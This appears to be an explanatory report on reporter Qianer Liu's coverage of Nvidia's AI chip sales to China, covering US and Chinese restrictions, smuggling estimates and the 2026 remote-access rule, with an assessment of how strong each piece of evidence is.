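# Qianer Liu's reporting on Nvidia, Chinese AI chips and export controls

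## Qianer Liu's work and the dispute over chip controls

Qianer Liu is a reporter in Hong Kong who covers semiconductors and artificial intelligence in Asia for The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business. Many of her best-known stories are about the sale of Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese buyers. The US government has restricted these sales since 2022, and the Chinese government has since begun to restrict them too. Liu has written about the brokers who smuggle the chips, what Chinese officials tell technology companies to buy, and Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative.

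Liu's biography at The Information lists earlier work at Lazada, an online retailer owned by the Chinese group Alibaba, and at the Financial Times, where she was a South China researcher and a China technology reporter. It gives no dates for these jobs, but The Information was publishing her exclusives by May 2024. On 26 June 2025, the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA, 2025) announced that she had won its Award for Young Journalist for a set of 2024 articles titled "The U.S. - China Tech Conflict". The judges wrote that several of the stories "drove follow-up investigations or public scrutiny". Her reporting on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also received an honorable mention in the global Scoop Award, which Reuters won.

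According to The Information, the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), an American association of business journalists, also gave Liu and Michael Roddan its 2024 small-newsroom prize for banking and finance for a series on risky online payments. It gave her TSMC stories an honorable mention. SABEW's *2025 best in business awards* (2026) lists among its honorable mentions a 2025 feature she wrote with two colleagues on Hock Tan, the head of the chip company Broadcom.

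### How she reports

The SOPA entry consisted of four articles in which Liu reported that Chinese officials had told companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, that smuggling had grown into an organized industry, that the US was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei, and that TSMC was finding it hard to stay neutral. The evidence behind these reports varies a good deal.

For *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024), Liu interviewed eight smugglers, employees of Nvidia and its distributors, people in the US Commerce Department and researchers on export policy. She identifies the brokers she quotes by first name only. Brokers have reasons to boast, but Liu also had evidence from procurement documents, the business records of a Shanghai broker, and a visit in May 2024 to a Hong Kong warehouse full of servers with banned chips. Other parts of the article rest on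 one man's word, including his account of how he got a large order past Nvidia's inspectors. Liu also printed replies from Nvidia and the server makers Dell and Supermicro, which all said they followed the export rules or required their partners to do so.

Her May 2024 article on the Chinese government's buying guidance had no such paper trail. Officials gave the guidance orally when companies registered plans for data centers. Liu relied on two people who worked with the technology companies and, for the details, on three people who took part in the conversations with the agencies. The two government bodies and the four companies did not respond to her, and Nvidia declined to comment. Readers can judge such a story only by how close its sources were to the events and by what happened afterwards.

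In October 2024 Liu reported the investigation involving TSMC, citing "two people with direct knowledge of the matter". The Commerce Department declined to comment, and TSMC said that it complied with the rules. The following month the department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips to Chinese clients. Reuters reported the order first, as Liu acknowledged in her follow-up. The order is decent corroboration that the department was worried about TSMC's Chinese customers, but it does not establish whether TSMC broke any rule.

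Her author page at The Information mixes these exclusives with short news items. It lists the exclusive "Nvidia Orders Halt to H20 Production After China Directive Against Purchases" under her name, directly below "Nvidia Tells Suppliers to Suspend H20 Chip Production", which has no byline. Counting them as two reports would count the same evidence twice. Other short items relay public events, such as a US lawmaker's bill on tracking chips, which appears between two of her exclusives. She also shares some bylines, including one with Scott Thurm, whom The Information lists as her co-author on an early story about Huawei's AI chips.

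Other reporters at The Information besides Liu also cover chips and China. Jing Yang, the publication's Asia bureau chief, told Leong (2026) in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* that Leo Schwartz, a colleague in New York, broke the news of the US rule on remote access to chips.

### Chips, foundries and software

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built them to draw video games, but they turned out to suit AI too, because an AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding them over and over.

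Developers build, or train, a model by passing huge quantities of text or other data through it and adjusting its numbers until its output improves. For the largest models, this takes thousands of chips, linked so closely that they act as one machine, for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A single request needs far less computing power, or compute, than training, and a company can spread its requests over many separate machines, though the total compute needed grows with the number of users. A chip that is too slow or too poorly connected for training may therefore still do well at inference, which is a large part of why the less powerful chips that Nvidia designs for China have found buyers.

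Nvidia sends its chip designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The most important foundry is TSMC. In her November 2024 article on TSMC, Liu explained that Morris Chang founded it in 1987 as the world's first dedicated foundry, which let other firms design chips without paying for factories. TSMC depends on American equipment, such as the Lam Research machines that etch circuit patterns into silicon, so the US can forbid it to make chips for a Chinese customer. The US did this with Huawei, which had been TSMC's second-largest customer. Huawei then turned to SMIC, a Chinese foundry, which made the processor for its Mate 60 phone in 2023. US controls on chipmaking tools limit what SMIC can produce.

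Software also ties customers to Nvidia. Developers program its chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and Liu reported that CUDA does not work well with some Chinese chips. A company that changes supplier therefore has to move its programs to different software, and bear the cost and delay, before it benefits from the new hardware.

### The US rules from 2019 to December 2026

The controls began with Huawei, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in May 2019. The listing bars American firms from selling Huawei controlled goods without a licence. In 2020 the department extended the ban to chips that foreign factories make with American equipment, and TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei.

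In 2022 the department widened its target from Huawei to China as a whole. It first sent letters to Nvidia and its American rival AMD limiting their exports of advanced AI chips, then wrote the limits into its regulations that October. A year later it banned more chips. Nvidia canceled many Chinese orders and within weeks brought out three weaker chips that complied with the new rules, including the H20.

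The Trump administration has changed course several times on chip sales to China. It halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. By the end of May 2026 the administration had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to congressional records marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import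 licenses* that by August some H200s were entering China under import licences that the Chinese authorities granted case by case.

Until November 2026, the controls mostly concerned where a chip physically went. A Chinese company could legally rent computing time on a banned chip in another country, and Liu noted in 2024 that Chinese firms were renting from Google and Microsoft, among others. The new rule closes this loophole, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

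The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, which the US bars from China, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small number next to the clusters companies use to train leading models. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

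To address smuggling routes, the same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It also makes it harder for foundries to treat a powerful chip from an unapproved designer as exempt from the controls. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May of that year.

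The department issued the rule in November 2026, while Jensen Huang was briefly out of his job as Nvidia's chief executive. Yang told Leong that she had seen no evidence that the department would repeal it now that Huang is back. As of December 2026, US policy permits the sale of H200s to approved buyers in China but restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies elsewhere.

### Three positions and the facts on which they differ

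Liu recommends no policy in her four articles. She comes closest when she writes that smuggling and overseas renting expose gaps in the controls, a judgment that people who want stricter enforcement could accept as easily as people who want the controls removed.

Supporters of the controls argue that better AI models need more compute and that China cannot yet make enough good chips of its own, so a shortage of foreign chips should slow Chinese AI. Morrison Foerster describes the aim since October 2022 as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models, both military and civilian. In its statement, BIS refers to keeping sensitive technology from uses that "threaten U.S. national security". On this view, the controls can succeed even if some chips get through, as long as they make compute scarcer and more expensive in China than it would otherwise be. A broker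 who supplies Chinese government buyers agreed about what is at stake, telling Liu that the buyers' most important purpose was to narrow the computing gap with the US.

Nvidia responds that the controls help its competitors. According to The Information's summary of his remarks, Huang has said that they allowed Chinese rivals to step up their efforts and gain market share. Huawei has the most to gain, since each customer that cannot buy from Nvidia has a reason to buy Huawei's next chip and learn its software. Nvidia also has money at stake. China's share of its data-center revenue fell from 19% in its 2023 fiscal year to a mid-single-digit percentage by early 2024, and the company blamed the US restrictions. Gregory Allen, a policy researcher in Washington, told Liu that Nvidia dislikes the controls because they hurt its business, and that even a smuggled chip is better for its finances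 than no sale. Nvidia disputed this and called gray-market resales a burden. Its commercial interest is a reason to check its argument that the controls help competitors, though that argument could still be right.

Beijing rarely explains its position in public, so outsiders mostly infer it from what officials tell companies to do. Liu read the 2024 guidance as an attempt to balance technological self-sufficiency against the goal of leading the world in technology. These goals conflict because buying Nvidia's chips gives Chinese companies better AI sooner but leaves them exposed to the next American ban. If they buy Chinese chips instead, they build up a domestic supplier but may fall behind in the meantime.

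Appeals to values or patriotism do little to distinguish these positions. Yang told Leong that the people who wanted Huang back at Nvidia and the people who did not both gave American national security as their main reason. Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact.

One question in the dispute is whether US rules or the Chinese government is keeping Nvidia's chips out of China. If it is US rules, Nvidia can fairly blame them for its lost sales, but if the Chinese government is turning the chips away, looser US rules would win back little of the market. Another question is how many restricted chips get in anyway. A large enough flow would weaken both the claim that the controls slow Chinese AI and the claim that they leave Chinese companies no choice but Huawei. The last question is how soon Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. The case for the controls depends on this not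 happening soon, while Nvidia's warning has force only if it will. The Chinese government has to decide how much foreign hardware to allow before anyone knows which side is right.

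## Who is keeping Nvidia's chips out of China: Washington or Beijing

Nvidia can sell a data-center chip in China only if the US government allows its export and the Chinese government lets companies buy it. In 2023 the US government was the obstacle. Chinese companies ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips that year, by Liu's count, but Nvidia never delivered some of them because the Commerce Department widened its ban in October. Nothing in her account suggests that Chinese officials had objected to the orders.

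Three years later the positions had largely reversed, at least for the chips the US was willing to sell. Liu's reports cover most of the steps in between.

### Guidance without much force

Her May 2024 article describes the first of these steps. Officials from China's top economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told companies including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to buy equal numbers of Chinese and foreign AI chips for new data centers. According to Liu, the government had never before set a specific guideline on where companies should buy AI chips. A company that wanted more foreign chips than Chinese ones had to state in writing how many American chips it had ordered and justify the decision.

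Officials had not yet strictly enforced any of this, and many companies kept buying while they waited to see whether anyone would be punished for ignoring it. Four people involved in the sales told Liu that Chinese companies had ordered at least 350,000 H20s for delivery in 2024, worth about $4 billion. That is about $11,400 a chip, less than a third of the roughly $37,500 that she valued each H100 at in a smuggler's warehouse. Two Chinese engineers said some firms were enthusiastic about the H20 because, in large numbers, it could run AI as efficiently as the better chips they could no longer get. Tencent was building several H20 clusters, and two people close to the company said the largest might exceed 60,000 chips, about a sixth of the H20s in Liu's count.

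The fall from $5 billion to $4 billion does not show that the guidance had an effect. The 2024 figure is a minimum, counted in May, for a new chip that many customers were still testing. The US had also just taken Nvidia's better products off the market. Liu wrote only that the guidance "could hurt" sales. In 2024, US rules determined which chips Nvidia could offer, and Chinese officials were making companies a little uneasy about buying them.

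Later events support her report on the direction of Chinese policy. In 2025 and 2026 officials again asked companies to explain their Nvidia purchases, and went much further than an equal split. The evidence for the one-to-one ratio is still the accounts of two people who worked with the companies.

### The H20 and the B30A

The licence requirement that halted H20 sales in April 2025 forced Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion charge (Carroll, 2026, *Nvidia's chips are back in China?*). Huang visited Beijing that month. The Information reported in May that during the visit he told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent that Nvidia was redesigning its chips again and could have samples as early as June.

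According to TechNode's summary of that story, Nvidia had told its Chinese customers that the Commerce Department would have to approve every future cut-down chip before export. Staying below the published limits, as Nvidia had done in 2023, would no longer be enough, and officials could refuse a chip after the company had paid to develop it.

In November 2025, the White House told other federal agencies that it would not allow sales of the B30A, Nvidia's latest scaled-down chip, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), which summarizes a story in The Information that cited three people. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers, who could have trained large language models on the chips by linking enough of them together. Two Nvidia employees said the company was changing the design in the hope that the administration would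 reconsider.

The B30A story supports the main point of the May report, since Nvidia did develop a new chip for China and its sale depended on a decision in Washington. It isn't clear whether the B30A was the chip Huang described in April. Neither TechNode nor Reuters names the reporter, so neither story can safely be credited to Liu.

Between these two reports, the Chinese government started turning away a chip that the US was prepared to let Nvidia sell. The US had reversed its position on the H20 and issued licences by August 2025, and Trump had struck a deal that gave the US government 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue. That month, Liu reported in two exclusives for The Information, first that China was demanding that companies halt Nvidia orders over security concerns, and then that Nvidia had ordered a halt to H20 production as a result.

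Another report, *China Nvidia GPU Demand Hot Despite Beijing Suppression*, supports the first of these. Chinese authorities summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance, asked why they were buying the H20 and raised concerns about information risks. The headline suggests that the companies still wanted the chips, so it is hard to blame the production halt on weak demand. The halt fits with an Nvidia spokesperson's statement to Reuters that November that the company had "zero share" of China's data-center market and left it out of its forecasts. But Nvidia had also lost the B30A by then, so the statement doesn't show how much of the loss China caused.

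### ByteDance's unused chips

In the same week as the B30A story, Reuters reported that China had told all new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would review projects further along case by case. Unlike the 2024 guidance, this policy banned foreign chips entirely from a whole class of data centers and applied to chips that companies had already paid for.

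In *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*, published by The Information in late 2025, Liu reported that the restrictions had reached ByteDance. The company had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company, according to three people with direct knowledge of its purchases. It stockpiled them because it needed computing power for more than a billion users and feared that the US might suddenly cut off supply. Two ByteDance employees told Liu that Chinese regulators had since blocked the company from using Nvidia chips in new data centers, leaving it with chips it could not use.

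ByteDance's stockpile would have protected it well against an American ban, because the US can block sales but has little control over chips already in China. But the restriction came from Chinese regulators, who can forbid the company to use chips it already has. Liu's account also implies that the Chinese policy went beyond the one Reuters described, unless ByteDance's new data centers had state funding.

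The evidence for the ban is weaker than the evidence for the purchases because it comes from two employees of one company. But what happened with the H200 makes the ban more believable.

### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, making the US more permissive than it had been since 2022. Under the arrangement, the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States and incur a 25% tariff there before going on to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

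Chinese technology companies wanted the H200. They had ordered more than two million for delivery in 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures that Carroll cites. Huang said in early January that customer demand was "quite high" and that Nvidia had "fired up" its supply chain. He expected no formal announcement from the Chinese government and said approval would show up as purchase orders.

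On 7 January The Information, citing two people, reported that the Chinese government had asked some technology companies to pause their H200 plans. According to Carroll, the government made the request because officials were still deciding whether to allow the chip, and on what terms, and did not want companies to rush to stockpile it first. The Information also expected the government to make companies buy some domestic chips. Liu's author page at The Information confirms that she wrote the story, along with a second exclusive that month, which reported that China was restricting Nvidia purchases to "special circumstances".

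The US caused some of the delay in those first weeks. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in early January that US officials were still working on the licence applications, and the US changed its licensing policy for the H200 only later that month. By May, the US had licensed about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com. If American paperwork had been the main obstacle, large shipments should have followed, but in mid-July a US official told Congress that hardly any chips had shipped.

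Liu had meanwhile reported in The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s to ease a shortage caused by soaring demand. The exclusive appeared between Trump's December decision and early July 2026, and later reports supported it. In August the Financial Times, also citing two people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November Reuters was reporting that several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

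The US licences let each company buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times. These companies each brought 10,000 into mainland China, about a tenth of what the US allowed. China's National Development and Reform Commission, which had to approve every purchase, wanted companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware noted that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips. In early November, around 600,000 H200s were sitting there because China had not approved large-scale imports.

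For most of 2026, then, the Chinese government restricted the H200 more tightly than the US did. US rules still keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China, and nobody knows whether Chinese officials would turn those away too. Because Blackwell chips are much better, Chinese companies would have more reason to lobby for them, and the government would have more reason to make an exception.

Liu writes that China is holding back the H200 to protect its domestic chipmakers. In 2024 she had written that escalating US controls prompted the Chinese government to focus on self-sufficiency. Nvidia could fairly use this to argue that Washington created the obstacle that Beijing now maintains. But that does little to support loosening the rules today, because the US has already loosened them twice, for the H20 and then for the H200, and both times Chinese officials stepped in to limit purchases.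 A longer period of stable American policy might have reassured them, but companies that had seen the US ban, license and tax the same chip within a few months had little reason to expect one.

### Nvidia stops shipping

The H200 did bring Nvidia some money. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reported that in August Nvidia forecast no data-center revenue from China, even though the first chips had shipped. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

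The Chinese sales were worth more than half as much as the H20s that Liu counted for the whole of 2024, so China's restrictions were far from a complete blockade. But they were only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter, against 19% in its 2023 fiscal year. The August forecast is also a reason not to read too much into Nvidia's guidance, since leaving China out did not mean that sales there would be zero.

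On 17 November Kress, by then the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. Reuters noted that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Neither government is known to have ordered the halt. One simple explanation is commercial, since there is little point in sending more chips to China when it won't admit those already in Hong Kong. But the halt came days after Huang resigned amid allegations that he had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* described heightened scrutiny of the company's China sales. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling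 AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Caixin (2026), in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, judged that the new management was clearly more cautious about China.

Both pressures probably played a part, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more. If political trouble in the US was the main reason, Washington was again keeping chips out of China that autumn, this time without changing its rules on the H200.

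### The disputed inference chip

Liu's most contested report on Nvidia's China business, *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, came out on 20 August 2026, while the first H200s were arriving. Liu wrote that Nvidia planned to begin shipping small batches of a chip tailored for China by the end of the year. She cited two employees and said that several Chinese customers had already placed orders. According to Reuters' *Nvidia to ship AI chip for China by year-end, The Information reports* (2026), the chip was a version of Nvidia's language processing unit (LPU), which uses technology licensed from the chip company Groq and works alongside graphics processors to make chatbots respond faster.

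The plan makes commercial sense, and Liu reported that the chip complied with US rules. But Nvidia would face more competition than it does in training chips, because Baidu and other Chinese companies already make their own inference chips.

Nvidia denied the story the same day. A spokesperson called the reporting "incorrect" and said the company had no LPU sales in China "today" and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", as quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026). Liu's report was about shipments later in the year, so it could be right even if Nvidia had no current sales. But the roadmap statement contradicts it, because her story was mainly about a chip designed for China. Nvidia could still sell a standard LPU there without contradicting its denial, if the US allowed it, and her sources may have been describing something like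 that. They may also have been wrong, or the plan may have changed.

Liu's August story has some outside support. Reuters had reported in March that Nvidia was preparing AI chips for the Chinese inference market, though it could not verify her story. No shipments appear to have been reported by early December, a few weeks before the date her sources gave. Until chips arrive or Nvidia says more, this is the least secure of her reports on Nvidia's chips for China, because an on-the-record denial contradicts its two sources, both unnamed employees. Liu also reported that it was unclear whether the Chinese government would approve the sales.

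## How many restricted chips reach China anyway

Licences and Nvidia's sales figures cover only the chips it sells openly to China. Chinese buyers have also smuggled in chips the US forbids them to have and rented many more in data centers abroad.

In an August 2024 investigation of chip smuggling, Liu found brokers who handled single orders worth more than $100 million. She noted that earlier press reports had described a small trade, with travelers carrying a few chips at a time across the border in their suitcases.

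### Distributors and a failed inspection

Nvidia generally authorizes server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, along with specialized dealers, to sell its chips rather than selling directly to the companies that use them. Large distributors sell to smaller ones, which resell to even smaller ones. Nvidia leaves it to the authorized distributors to check buyers, including whether the chips are bound for a country under US controls. Each seller knows its own customer, but the final user may be several sales away from an authorized distributor. The eight brokers told Liu that some distributors checked carelessly, and that they themselves had bought restricted chips through shell companies that hid the Chinese buyer.

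An electrical appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, through a Malaysian broker who called himself William. The order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia. According to William, Nvidia's staff found the servers installed in a rented data center in Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia, and left. Soon afterwards the servers went to China through Hong Kong.

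If his account is right, the inspectors confirmed that the equipment was properly installed, as they had come to do, but a single visit can show only where a server is that day.

Mike, a broker in Hong Kong, said he had obtained thousands of restricted chips from server makers and distributors, including Dell and Supermicro, through "strong personal relationships" with their sales staff. Dell replied that it requires its resellers to follow export rules and may drop those that don't. Supermicro said it investigates if it learns that a third party has exported its products without a licence. Nvidia said it insists that customers and partners obey the controls. These statements and the brokers' accounts could all be true, because the companies described what they demand of the next firm in the chain and what they do once they hear of a breach.

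Gregory Allen argued that Nvidia earns more from a smuggled chip than from no sale, as long as it does not do the smuggling itself, and he did not accuse it of doing so. He also told Liu that he would not expect Nvidia to do anything the official guidance did not explicitly require, which fits with a single inspection and no follow-up. His argument about incentives is weaker when chips are scarce, because Nvidia could then sell the same H100 to Microsoft or Meta. Nvidia rejected the argument, and Liu wrote that it was unclear how much the company's leaders knew.

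### The buyers

Many Chinese internet and AI companies at first avoided smuggled chips because they feared damaging their relationship with Nvidia. After the US widened its ban in October 2023, they had to wait several months for the H20, and three brokers told Liu that some technology companies bought banned chips instead. Some contracts in the procurement documents she saw were in the names of employees of China's largest listed technology companies.

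State-owned enterprises and local governments were major buyers too. Their purchasing rules forbade buying from illicit sellers, so they bought through government-approved suppliers and could deny knowing where the chips came from. William said he sometimes never spoke to the real customer, even after orders worth millions of dollars, so even a cooperative smuggler may not know who is using the chips. State bodies were buying smuggled Nvidia chips while officials were urging companies to buy Chinese ones.

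Restricted Nvidia chips may also reach China through universities. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies university purchases as one of three probable routes, based on Chinese government records, trade data and corporate filings. Kondi wrote the study for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade.

### What the brokers' numbers imply

William's order was for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. Mike's warehouse held 600 servers with 4,800 H100s, valued at about $180 million, or $37,500 a chip. He sold them for about $230 million, or roughly $47,900 a chip, a 28% markup. The two brokers worked in different places and reported similar prices, which makes both accounts a little more believable.

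The markup is also a rough measure of how tight the controls were. If H100s had been almost impossible to get, Chinese technology companies could have bid the price much higher, so a premium of 28% suggests that brokers were finding plenty of chips in early 2024. However, this was only one consignment, and the price doesn't include other problems for the buyer, such as delay and the risk of seizure.

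These accounts are much less informative about the total. The two consignments add up to 7,200 chips. Liu wrote that "scores" of small firms were in the business and that a single order often brought in more than $100 million. If 40 firms had each filled one $100 million order at $50,000 a chip, they would have moved 80,000 chips, but her evidence fits a much smaller or larger number equally well. All eight brokers said they had succeeded, so her sample leaves out anyone who was caught or gave up. Brokers may also sell to each other, so adding up their sales could count some chips twice.

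The Hong Kong warehouse is the strongest evidence. Morrison Foerster notes that the US treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so those 4,800 chips had already reached a place the rules were meant to keep them out of, whoever bought them next.

### Estimates of the total

Researchers had more evidence to work with by 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measured smuggling in H100-equivalents, a unit in which a faster chip counts as more than one H100. It found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted by the end of 2025. Indictments are only accusations, but US prosecutors, unlike reporters, can compel companies to hand over records.

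Epoch AI then allowed for undetected smuggling and estimated with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. The low end would be right only if almost all smuggling had been detected, which is hard to believe because smugglers depend on secrecy.

Epoch AI put the documented chips at about a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made itself, which implies some 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those other sources. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the range and well over half at the high end. The difference matters a great deal for policy, because the controls have forced Chinese companies to rely mainly on chips they can buy legally or make at home only if the low end is right.

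Other estimates are of a similar size. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. This is a count of chips, so it could agree with Epoch AI's median if many of them were faster than the H100. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, though the figure may include chips that arrived in 2026. These estimates may also rely on some of the same evidence, so they may not confirm each other independently.

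Customs data provide a partial check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At William's price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 64,000 H100s. The gap is consistent with the route William described, but two countries can record the same goods differently for innocent reasons, particularly when a shipment passes through a third place. The comparison also misses chips declared as other goods, as Mike told Liu his were.

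Smugglers also supplied Nvidia's newer chips. The Financial Times found that Chinese buyers obtained $1 billion of restricted chips in the three months after the US tightened its controls in 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The chips included the B200, which is far more powerful than the H100s in Mike's warehouse.

### Renting chips abroad

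A Chinese company can also train a model without importing chips, by sending its data and programs over the internet to a data center in, say, Malaysia, and downloading the trained model. Until the remote access rule of November 2026, companies could do this openly.

By 2026, renting chips remotely had probably become at least as important as smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China had remote access to the equivalent of about one million H100s that year and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI compute.

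The difference between the two routes matters because the US can cut off access to a rented chip. The new rule does this by requiring a licence for remote access to more than about 760 H100s. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported the rule in advance.

The rule's full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers chips already abroad. If a data center later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. This exemption is large for a company like ByteDance, and it may be hard to police because the same chips can be switched from running a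 recommender to training a language model.

The Commerce Department cited a 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can still comment until 19 January 2027, and some have reason to because, according to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of past rentals to Chinese companies. The department may not accept that all of those rentals were lawful, even though many in the industry had treated them that way.

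The effect on Chinese developers could be large. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The rule doesn't cut off all access, since it allows licences and smaller rentals. Jing Yang told Leong that DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on.

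Enforcement will depend on data centers and chip exporters finding out who ultimately owns their customers, a job distributors did badly in Liu's account. Data centers have an advantage over distributors because their customers keep coming back and can be checked again. The rule's separate licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia came more than two years after William described his route through the country. By then he was helping clients set up companies in Australia, which is not on the new list.

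### Megaspeed and Century Litong

The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, involve both routes. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded it in 2023. Nvidia gave it a sought-after partner status within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Grunewald writes that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

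US investigators suspect that Megaspeed also helped send chips into China, and the Justice Department has taken over the case. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in 2025 that US personnel had found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at a Malaysian technology park. Boxed servers might be waiting to be installed or to be shipped elsewhere, so this is only grounds for suspicion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. On 23 November 2026, the US put it on its trade blacklist, together with Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore.

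Reuters has since reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, covering about $13.3 billion of deals for controlled Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*). The total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it overstates what Megaspeed bought. Under one $1.1 billion agreement, Megaspeed was to supply an extra 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is about 60 times the threshold in the new rule.

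Reuters found no evidence in the documents that hardware had reached China, and could not tell who had used the computing power. Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules. The documents are therefore better evidence of how large the rental business had become than of smuggling.

The smuggling allegation centers on another company, Shanghai Century Litong. In November 2026, The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* reported that Alice Huang helped ship at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The network around Century Litong moved 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's summary, *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*. Neither source confirms that Liu reported the story, so this report credits The Information.

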